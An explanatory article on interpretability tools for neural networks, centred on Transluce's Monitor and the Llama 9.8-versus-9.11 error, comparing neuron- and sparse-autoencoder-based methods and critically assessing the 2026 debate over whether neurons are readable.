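# User-facing tools for interpreting neural networks and editing models

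## What do these tools look at, and who uses them?

A user-facing interpretability tool is software that turns the internal activity of a neural network into something a person can read, question and act on. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Developers design this process but don't specify what the network learns from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

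### Tokens, layers, neurons and activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies by model, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the model's layers update in turn. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chat window shows only the text of the reply.

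The layers contain neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. In many image networks the function is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero.

Take an invented neuron with three inputs and the weights 0.5, −1 and 1:

| Token | Inputs | Weighted sum | Activation |
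|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 2, 1, 3 | 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| "the" | 1, 4, 1 | 0.5 − 4 + 1 = −2.5 | 0 |

The neuron is active at "Rome" and inactive at "the", and its output is one of the inputs to later layers. Researchers also use "activations" for the whole list of numbers at a given layer and token.

Real models have too many neurons to read one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model above, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Its neurons use a more complicated function than ReLU, and their activations can be negative or positive. One neuron has strongly negative activations on text about Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest, and strongly positive ones on phrases such as "east coast".

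### Features, exemplars and sparse autoencoders

A feature is any internal unit, such as a single neuron, or any direction that a tool treats as standing for one concept. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of numbers in a layer, such as 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another.

A network's features are unlabeled, so people usually find out what a feature stands for by collecting exemplars, the stored texts or images that activate it most strongly. Choi and colleagues show a Llama neuron whose exemplars include a request for code in reinforcement learning (training by reward), a passage on the settings of one of its algorithms, and a sentence about a vehicle that learns to steer. A human annotator and an automatic system wrote nearly the same description of the neuron, saying that it responds to terms from reinforcement learning.

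Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description covers their exemplars. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models often have more features to represent than neurons, so they spread each feature over several neurons.

The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this mixing. It is a second network, and it learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

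x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the original list of numbers, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature at the current token. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that turns x into the strengths f and a decoder that rebuilds x from them. There are many more strengths than numbers in x. Training penalises any difference between x and its reconstruction, as well as the use of many features at once, so almost all the strengths should be zero for any one token.

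Neither penalty involves human concepts, so a person or another language model still has to look at each feature's exemplars and propose a label. Hussein and colleagues map 16,384 labelled features of one of Google's Gemma models. A large share of these features concern programming, which probably reflects the training data.

### Measuring and changing a model

Attribution is an estimate of how much a neuron or feature contributed to a particular output. In the simplest case, it is the neuron's activation multiplied by a weight. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and a neuron in the next layer gives it a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to that neuron's sum. Across many layers, tools can't calculate contributions this exactly and have to approximate them.

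Ablation means setting a neuron or feature to zero, or to its average value, and running the model again to see what changes. The result of this experiment can disagree with the contribution calculated by attribution, for instance when other neurons make up for the missing one.

Steering means strengthening or weakening features while the model runs, without changing its weights. With a sparse autoencoder, a user might strengthen a "cats" feature. The decoder then builds an altered list of numbers, and the model continues from that list instead of the original. When the user turns steering off, the old behaviour returns.

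Weight editing makes a lasting change to chosen parameters, aimed at one fact or behaviour. In the example above, an editor might replace the weight −1 with another number and save the result. The hard part is knowing which of several billion weights to change.

Fine-tuning also permanently changes weights, but the developer supplies further examples instead of choosing which weights to change. Gradient descent, the procedure that originally trained the model, then adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on those examples. Fine-tuning therefore requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

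### The people who use the tools

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) sort the audiences for interpretability by the decisions each has to make. Those decisions are a better guide to what a tool must show than technical skill alone.

Most existing software serves interpretability researchers, who want to know how a model computes something, whether or not anything is wrong with the model. According to Lincroft and colleagues, its interfaces require familiarity with a model's internals, and the supporting code libraries require a programmer who knows how language models are built.

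Developers want to fix a model's failures. They need to know which failures share a cause, and whether to change the training data, the weights or the instructions. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together", an example Orgad and colleagues give, does little to help with this. Developers can also try a new prompt or fine-tune the model without looking inside it, so a tool has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes.

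An auditor has to judge a model that someone else built, and needs a summary of the whole system more than an explanation of one answer. The first obstacle is access, because most methods need the weights, and companies keep the weights of many leading models private. Anthropic has examined activations in a safety audit of its own model Claude, but an outside auditor would need access to the model's internals to do the same. Showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is harder still, and Orgad and colleagues regard it as largely unsolved even for models whose weights are public.

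The usual example of a domain expert is a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs and gains little from a map of active pixels. So far, domain experts are mostly intended users of these tools. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review from late 2025, found no implementation in medicine of mechanistic interpretability, which studies models' internal computations. Researchers have used related methods to study whether language models rely on patients' demographic details in clinical predictions, but doctors do not yet use these methods in practice.

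People who chat with an assistant mainly want to know whether to trust an answer, and perhaps to adjust how the assistant behaves. Before building their own interface, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students read a model's intermediate states as tokens. Ten of the thirteen had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the standard display. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting in their own prompts, but participants struggled to design experiments to test whether it held in general. Several asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model actually used what they saw. If these students had trouble with a heatmap, most people will too, because philosophy graduates are unusually patient compared with other chat users.

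### From CNNVis to language models

Researchers first studied the insides of neural networks largely by hand. Around 2014, researchers visualized what the parts of an image classifier had learned and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Others examined language networks neuron by neuron and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Interactive tools followed because networks were too large to inspect by hand.

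CNNVis, which Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) describe in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, groups neurons that have similar average activations across image classes. It shows each neuron as the five image patches that activate it most, and experts can drag a neuron to another cluster if they think it is badly grouped. In one case study, an expert used CNNVis to examine a network whose training had stalled. He saw that most of the weights were negative, and then that whole clusters of neurons had zero activation on every class. Training had stalled because the ReLU function turns negative sums into zeros, and a neuron that outputs only zeros receives no updates. He added a step that rescales each layer's sums before the ReLU, and the network trained to an error of 9.43%, compared with about 11.3% for the standard version it derived from. The diagnosis is convincing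 evidence that the tool helps, since the expert had already failed to find the fault by printing debugging information. The lower error is weaker evidence, because such rescaling often improves networks anyway. Three members of the expert team that helped design the tool were also co-authors of the paper.

In *ACTIVIS*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) describe a tool they designed with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook and deployed on the company's machine learning platform. Its main view is a table with neurons as columns. A row can be a single example or the average over a subset that the user defines, such as all questions containing a certain phrase.

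Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. The classifier often labels "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" as a request for a description, although the answer is a number, and many of the other misclassified questions also begin with "What is". That opening looks like a spurious cue, something a model relies on although it isn't properly relevant to the task. The hypothetical user in this example makes a subset of all such questions, sees no clear pattern in its activations, and goes on to train new models with other settings. In the real case studies, three employees each had a one-hour session in which they answered questions about their work, were introduced to ActiVis, and then tried it on their own models. One noticed neurons that never activated and decided to change her training settings. The paper does not report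 whether her model improved, and it leaves the effect of ActiVis on training to a later study.

Summit (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) summarises how a network handles an entire class of images. For InceptionV1, a widely used image classifier, the researchers used the 1.2 million images in ImageNet to count which neurons were most active for each class and which earlier neurons fed them most strongly. A ranking algorithm then picked out the most important neurons and connections, which Summit draws as an "attribution graph". The graph for the tench, a freshwater fish, contains a feature for hands holding a fish. InceptionV1 classifies tench accurately, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed this association. Because the graph is based on counts, someone would have to ablate the feature to learn how much the prediction depends on the hands.

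Researchers then turned mainly to language models, and by mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Neuronpedia, an open-source site started in 2023, lets users search about 50 million features and other directions. Monitor, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2024, connects a model's answer to clusters of neurons with descriptions and lets the user steer those clusters. Silico, a commercial platform for developers, adds an AI agent that plans and runs experiments, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*.

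### Three design questions

It is unclear how far software should find and label features by itself. The experts who used CNNVis could correct a cluster by hand, but nobody will check 458,752 neurons that way, and an unchecked label may be wrong.

"Hands holding fish" is a phrase that someone attached to a pattern of activity. Users have to take it on trust unless they can trace the summary from a cluster to its neurons, and from there to the images that activate them.

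Another question is whether a person's understanding should decide how a model is repaired. The expert with the stalled network chose his remedy because he had seen the cause. The ActiVis user who asked the "What is" questions had a suspicion and went back to trying other settings, which she could have done without looking inside the model. Transluce built Monitor on an explicit answer to each of these questions.

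## How does one tool lead a user from a wrong answer to a repair?

Monitor combines a chat window with a view of the model's neurons. Transluce released it in October 2024 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Monitor*. In one of their examples, a user asks whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and Llama wrongly picks 9.11. Steinhardt's December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, presents Monitor as a way to understand why language models so often make this mistake.

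The user could ask Llama to explain its answer, but Llama would generate the explanation as more text, which might not match the computation behind the answer. Monitor instead lets the user look for an explanation in the model's neurons.

### From the answer to a list of neurons

Choi and colleagues used a language model to describe every neuron in advance, based on its exemplars. Each neuron has one description for strongly positive activations and another for strongly negative ones, so the database holds more than 900,000 short phrases. When Llama finishes its reply, Monitor selects neurons and shows their descriptions.

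The user can rank neurons by activation or by attribution. Raw activations are hard to compare because an activation of 3 may be ordinary for one neuron and extreme for another. Monitor therefore divides each activation by an extreme value from that neuron's usual range. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the selection rules from Monitor's released code. By default, Monitor shows a neuron only if its activation on some token in the conversation is among the highest or lowest 1 in 100,000 for that neuron. It also leaves out neurons whose descriptions an automatic filter has marked as uninteresting.

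Attribution measures something closer to what the user wants to know. Monitor calculates it for one token of the reply:

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logarithm of the token's probability rises as the neuron's activation rises. Suppose that Llama answers "9.11". Both numbers start with "9.", so the token that decides the answer is "11". Here are three invented neurons:

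| Description | Activation | Extreme value | Activation ÷ extreme value | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question marks | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Bible verses | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Decimal fractions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Ranking the neurons by activation puts the question-mark neuron first, although it hardly affects the answer, while ranking them by attribution puts the Bible neuron first. The decimal neuron has a negative attribution because it makes "11" less likely.

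An attribution of 0.30 means that setting the neuron's activation to zero would lower the log-probability of "11" by an estimated 0.30, which multiplies the probability by about 0.74. If Llama gave "11" a probability of 60%, that would fall to about 44%. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero, but in a large network it often doesn't.

Ranking neurons by attribution also makes their descriptions less reliable. Choi and colleagues based each description on the texts that activate the neuron most. They note that neurons with high attribution often have more moderate activations, and that the descriptions may not fit the texts that produce these. So a neuron described as "Bible verses" might contribute to the answer about 9.11 through a weaker response that its description doesn't cover.

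### Grouping the neurons

Even with a strict filter, Monitor lists far too many neurons for a user to read. Dasdan and colleagues ran 54 moral questions through it, with replies of up to 600 tokens. It listed between 35,416 and 80,809 neurons for each question, or 8% to 18% of the neurons in the model.

Programmers use software called linters to flag suspicious passages in code. Monitor's "AI linter" does something similar for neurons, and works as follows:

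1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shortens each neuron's description.
2. An embedding model turns each shortened description into a list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A clustering algorithm starts with every description on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups. It stops when the closest remaining groups are, on average, more than 0.6 apart. On this scale, 0 means that two lists point in the same direction and 1 means that they are unrelated.
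4. GPT-4o-mini reads the descriptions in each group, writes a title for the group, and scores how similar the descriptions are, from 1 for the most similar to 7.

Monitor shows a cluster only if it contains at least three neurons and has a good similarity score. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the prominent clusters included ones about the September 11 attacks and Bible verses.

Associations with dates and Bible verses would be spurious cues in a question about decimals, but they could explain the wrong answer. In American dates, 9/11 comes after 9/8, and in the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. A model that treated the numbers as dates or verses would put 9.11 after 9.8, and might then call it bigger.

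The linter compares only the wording of descriptions, which limits what a user can learn from a cluster. Dasdan and colleagues point out that the pipeline tests each neuron's description against its activations but never tests a cluster's title this way. The wording also doesn't show how a neuron affects the answer, so the linter would group two neurons labelled "Bible verses" even if they pushed the answer in opposite directions.

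*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Transluce, addresses the problem of opposing effects. Its method groups neurons by how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. Neurons count as similar only if they match on both measurements. The paper compares this method with three standard clustering algorithms, using the same measurements on questions about state capitals. With the standard algorithms, between 10% and 23% of neuron pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 0.1% or less with ADAG. This matters for repair because turning off a cluster whose neurons cancel each other out may change very little.

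The linter can also return too many clusters. It produced an average of 575 per moral question, which is fewer items than a list of 50,000 neurons but still more than most people will read. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails to show informative clusters, and suggest that users could guide it towards the concepts they want to explore.

### Turning a concept off

The user can test this suspicion in Monitor by typing a phrase such as "Bible verses" and choosing to weaken or strengthen that concept. To switch the concept off, Monitor finds the 500 neurons in the database whose descriptions best match the phrase, sets their activations to zero, and runs Llama again. This is steering, so the repair is temporary.

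Five hundred neurons are about 0.1% of the model. The search covers the whole database, so many of the 500 may have played no part in the original answer. The user doesn't have to pick neurons one by one, but ends up changing hundreds that they have probably never looked at.

Meng and colleagues tested the edits on 1,280 number comparisons:

| Neurons turned off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
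| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible verses | 76% |
| Several suspect concepts together | 79% or 77% |

The last row has two figures because the table in *Monitor* gives 79% and the text gives 77%. The difference affects how much the additional concepts seem to help. Turning off the Bible neurons alone already gives 76%, so the others add three percentage points by the table and only one by the text. With 1,280 comparisons, chance alone can move a result by two or three points, and I would not read much into either figure. (That is also why the spread among the random edits is unremarkable.)

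The improvement from disabling the Bible neurons is much too large to be chance. Llama got about 270 more comparisons right, starting from a score barely better than a coin toss. The random edits show that the improvement doesn't come from disabling just any neurons. But Llama still got almost a quarter of the comparisons wrong, so the Bible neurons can't be the only cause of its errors.

Some of the clusters that the linter surfaced had no effect when Meng and colleagues turned them off, so a user should treat a cluster as only a possible cause until steering confirms it. These failures also help the case for the Bible neurons, because they suggest that turning off just any concept active in the conversation won't correct the answer. The researchers also warn of possible overfitting, meaning that an edit chosen because it works on this kind of comparison may not work on others. The test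 covers only number comparisons, and a model without its Bible neurons may well do worse on questions about the Bible.

### Why does Llama get it wrong?

An edit can work even if the user's explanation for it is wrong. The Bible neurons may lead Llama to order numbers as if they were verses, but Meng and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant associations might merely interfere with the comparison.

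If Llama orders numbers like verses, turning off the neurons should help with pairs such as 9.8 and 9.11, which verses and decimals order differently, but make little difference to pairs such as 9.2 and 9.31, which they order the same way. If the neurons are a distraction, turning them off should help with both kinds of pair. An overall score of 76% doesn't show which explanation is right.

The neuron labels may also be misleading. Choi and colleagues report that some "bible" neurons in Llama activate on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that this may be due to superposition, in which several concepts share a neuron. If so, the label might only reflect which texts activate the neuron most, and the neuron might cause the error through a different concept.

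*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes the mistake to tokenization, without mentioning the Bible. Models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". They then compare the last pieces and treat 9.11 as larger because 11 is larger than 9. This explanation is compatible with Monitor's finding, since a number split into three pieces looks much like a chapter and verse. But tokenization alone would predict the same error for every pair of this form.

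Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested five such pairs on the same Llama model. The model made the error on 9.8 against 9.11 and on 10.9 against 10.11, but correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. Both errors involve a number ending in .11. This fits the idea that particular associations cause the error better than the idea that tokenization in general does, although five pairs are very few.

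Sandoval's main finding is that the error depends on how the user lays out the question. Llama always answered correctly when "Answer:" followed the question, and always incorrectly when the question and answer were labeled "Q:" and "A:". The numbers were the same each time, so any associations they have can't fully explain the error. The layout must affect whether those associations matter, or cause the error in some other way.

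He then repaired the error through attention, the part of each layer that passes information between tokens. Each of the 32 attention heads in a layer of this model has a pattern that determines how much every token draws on the earlier ones. Sandoval saved the patterns from layer 10 while Llama answered the question correctly, then inserted them while it processed the layout that causes the error. Llama then gave the right answer. The same procedure failed at layers 9 and 11, and copying the whole output of a layer produced gibberish. Inserting the patterns from the failing layout into the working one caused the error.

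Sandoval also claims that the heads with even numbers handle numerical comparison, and that any eight of them are enough for the repair. There are good reasons to doubt the details:

- He ran the model at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. His 1,000 successful trials are therefore close to one trial repeated 1,000 times.
- The repair worked on only one of the two pairs that showed the error, although the text says that it generalises to 80% of the pairs.
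- The paper says in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads, and in another that eight are enough. An appendix also lists the "Q:" and "A:" layout as the one that works.
- Testing every combination of heads 50 times, as the paper describes, would take more than six million runs. It gives a total computing time of four to five hours.

The transplant at layer 10 may still be real, but someone else should repeat it before anyone relies on the claim about even and odd heads.

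Sandoval also ran Monitor's code on both layouts and examined neurons that respond to "9.11". He picked eight that were more active when Llama made the error, then tried suppressing them and steering them towards their values in the working layout. Neither repaired the answer. One of the eight had an activation of 1.80 in the failing layout and 1.68 in the working one, which leaves little to correct. His result is compatible with the one in *Monitor*, because Meng and colleagues turned off 500 neurons chosen by meaning, while Sandoval changed eight chosen by their difference between layouts. If the cause is spread over hundreds of neurons, changing eight of them will do very little.

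Research on a related task offers some support for the distraction explanation. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55% of these questions correctly. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the larger number from the model's activations, and it was right 95% of the time. So the activations contain the correct comparison much more often than the model gives it, as one would expect if something interferes later. But a probe shows only that the information is there, and Yuchi and colleagues did not investigate how the model uses it.

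They also found that models made no errors when comparing two numbers in the same notation. Since 9.8 and 9.11 are in the same notation, the fault Monitor's users see must depend on the particular numbers or the prompt.

### Three principles and what they rule out

Meng and colleagues state three design principles for Monitor, and the example of 9.8 and 9.11 shows how each of them works in practice.

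Monitor's designers hold that AI should surface findings for the user. This rules out a tool that displays all the data and leaves the user to think of a good question. ActiVis, for instance, relies on an engineer to define the subset of examples that might be interesting. Hardly anyone who sees a mistake about decimals would think of searching for Bible verses. In their letter announcing the organisation, Transluce's founders compare a person studying an AI system to an explorer in a vast cavern, and want teams of AI agents to map it. But users may never learn about what the agents miss. Monitor reduces this risk by letting the user type a concept that the linter hasn't suggested, though the user has to think of it first.

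Users should also be able to trace a finding back to its evidence. In Monitor, they can go from a cluster to its neurons, and from a neuron to the exemplars behind its description. A tool that only reported that Llama had confused decimals with Bible verses would not meet this requirement, because users couldn't discover that a "bible" neuron also responds to unrelated text. Nor would summaries that discard the underlying data, even if they are accurate on average.

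Provenance in this sense lets a user trace a label back to its evidence. It doesn't establish that the neuron caused the answer, so the user also needs attribution and steering. It is weakest during repair, when a short typed phrase selects 500 neurons at once. A careful user could check them, but few people will read 500 descriptions to correct one answer.

The remaining principle is that understanding should be "in the driver's seat", meaning that a person should first form an idea of why the model fails and then choose the repair based on that idea. This rules out a program that tries thousands of edits and keeps whichever raises the score. It also rules out ordinary fine-tuning as the first response to an error, because fine-tuning can succeed without anyone learning what was wrong.

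This principle is the hardest to meet, because repairs without understanding can work very well. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on comparisons in mixed notation, its accuracy rose from 55% to 96%. They also tried adding a training objective based on their probe, to improve the model's internal comparison as well as its answers. Across seven models, this raised average accuracy from 92% to 95%, but Llama did slightly worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning.

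Fine-tuning's 96% and Monitor's 76% come from different tasks, so they don't show that fine-tuning is better for 9.8 and 9.11. They do show that a higher score on the original error is a poor argument for understanding its cause. A better argument would be that a developer who understands the cause can predict which other inputs will fail, or what a repair might damage. For example, the Bible verse explanation gives a developer reason to test section numbers and software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. Turning off the responsible neurons might correct the model's decimal comparisons but break its version comparisons.

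### What is known about its users

Meng and colleagues interviewed users while designing Monitor, but report no controlled user study. Such a study would give the same faulty model to similar people, some with Monitor and some without it, and compare their diagnoses and repairs. The score of 76% measures an edit that Monitor's developers chose, so it doesn't show how often other people would find that edit or how long they would spend on irrelevant clusters.

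The other reports come from people who chose to use the tool. One person, commenting on the letter from Transluce's founders, had asked Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The commenter had tried for some time to debug such errors with sparse autoencoders, so this is encouraging, but it is an anecdote about one word.

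Dasdan and colleagues used Monitor in their research only to observe neurons. For each kind of moral question, about 5% of the neurons they analysed had descriptions related to ethics. In variants of the trolley problem, where the model must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five, the highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third by activation, compared with ninth in the other questions. The researchers did not turn any of these neurons off, and they leave open whether the neurons influenced Llama's moral judgments.

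## How are features found and labelled without a person?

Transluce filled Monitor's database with neurons and used software to write a description of each one, so the label "Bible verses" was there before anyone asked about 9.8 and 9.11. Both choices were open to dispute. Much of the field then preferred the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because it considered neurons too polysemantic to label. By late 2026, several groups had gone back to neurons, and newspapers had covered the debate.

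### The sparse autoencoder as a catalogue

An SAE's encoder computes the feature strengths f from x, the activations at one token:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of weights with one row per feature, and b_pre and b_enc are lists of constants. The decoder then rebuilds x from the strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. In the classic version, training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible on average over a large body of text:

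loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a weight that the developer sets. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Suppose x is (3, 4), the constants are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild x exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or from 5 of the third direction alone. Training favours the second solution because its total strength is lower. If inputs like (3, 4) were common and the third direction didn't exist yet, training would tend to create it.

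The dictionary therefore reflects which combinations of numbers are frequent in the data and how many entries it can hold. The loss doesn't measure what the model does with x in its later layers, so an SAE can use an entry for a pattern the model never uses, or miss a rare one that matters a great deal.

The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features turned up again from a different start. This makes it harder to use an SAE's features as a catalogue of the model's concepts. Two tools built on the same model could explain the same answer with different features. An auditor who searches for a feature about deception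 and finds none has learned little, because another training run might have produced one.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list further defects. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the leftover error has no label, although the model may depend on it. Features can also "split", so that one concept is divided among several features, or undergo "absorption", in which a general feature doesn't activate where a more specific one covers the case. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake". Researchers who trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, concluded that the standard scores for SAEs often can't show whether an SAE has captured anything the model learned.

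### Can a few neurons do the same job?

Neurons avoid most of these problems. They are the same for everyone who opens the model, nobody has to train a second network to find them, and there is no leftover error. The objection to using neurons was that the model spreads each concept over so many of them that a list of neurons would be useless.

Arora and colleagues tested this on grammar, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in number, such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". Harder pairs put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to rank the model's units by attribution and another 40 to test the ranking. In the test, they kept the highest-ranked units intact and set the rest to their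 average activations.

They measured the model's preference as its score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, and calculated:

faithfulness = (preference with only the chosen units intact − preference with none intact) ÷ (preference of the whole model − preference with none intact)

If the preference for "are" is 5 points in the whole model, 1 point with everything averaged, and 4.8 points with everything except the chosen units averaged, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.95. The researchers also averaged only the chosen units, to check that the preference then disappeared.

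About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, roughly matching SAE features. Earlier work had found that neurons did much worse, which the paper attributes to two choices. One was that researchers had mostly looked at the output of the part of the layer that contains the neurons, where each number is a weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in the layer. Using the activations themselves made the necessary set about 100 times smaller.

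A different attribution method, RelP, closed the small gap that remained. The older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed at their current values, so contributions add up from layer to layer. It needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

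This result removes a good reason to prefer SAEs, but it doesn't show that neurons are better. The main experiment covers one rule of English grammar in four templates and compares neurons with one published family of SAEs. It also doesn't test whether a person could interpret the 200 neurons, since a small set of polysemantic neurons would pass just as well.

### The claim that most neurons are readable

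On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that the field had been wrong about polysemantic neurons. In 2020 he co-authored the work that introduced the best-known evidence for superposition, a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says he misread that circuit. He argues that if the network were storing the car feature in the dog neurons, later neurons should read the combination back out, and none do. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

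His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. The original's last layer had almost no neurons he could interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons in the new version are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, the smallest versions should have packed unrelated concepts together. Instead, they had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

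His evidence for language models is thinner. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues looked at "poles", the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and criteria, so comparing their results doesn't show how much more interpretable neurons have become.

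Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single job. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth "recursive generalization" and counts it as orderly, and each step does lead naturally to the next. But almost any two things can look related with enough intermediate steps, and someone who reads the label "iy" in a tool won't expect the neuron to respond to "do it yourself".

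The replies were mixed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

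Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because one could label nearly every neuron accurately and still not know how the model combines neurons to plan an essay or tell a lie. Accurate labels would be valuable for a tool like Monitor even without that larger understanding, so it matters whether the 90% is correct.

### How many neurons does a token need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. At every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%.

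If so few neurons matter at any one token, a tool could ignore the others. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether this holds more widely, by allowing 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting the neurons each one needed. In the families of ordinary, or "dense", models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

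| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, far above Goodfire's 7.8%. Part of the difference is that Goodfire's count excluded neurons in its model's shared expert, which handles every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included those neurons, Goodfire's rule kept about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

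These results come from a blog post by a group with no earlier posts on the site, but the method is simple and anyone with the open models can repeat it. The results don't contradict the claim that neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. They do show that there would be 286,000 labels to read for one token, which is more than anyone can go through, however good the labels are.

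The 200 neurons in the grammar experiment are enough to make Llama choose between "is" and "are". That is a much narrower task than keeping all of a model's predictions nearly unchanged, which takes the hundreds of thousands in Gemma. A user who asks why the model wrote "11" after "9." is also asking about one particular choice between outputs. This is a reason for tools to start from that choice and use attribution, as Monitor can, instead of listing whatever is active.

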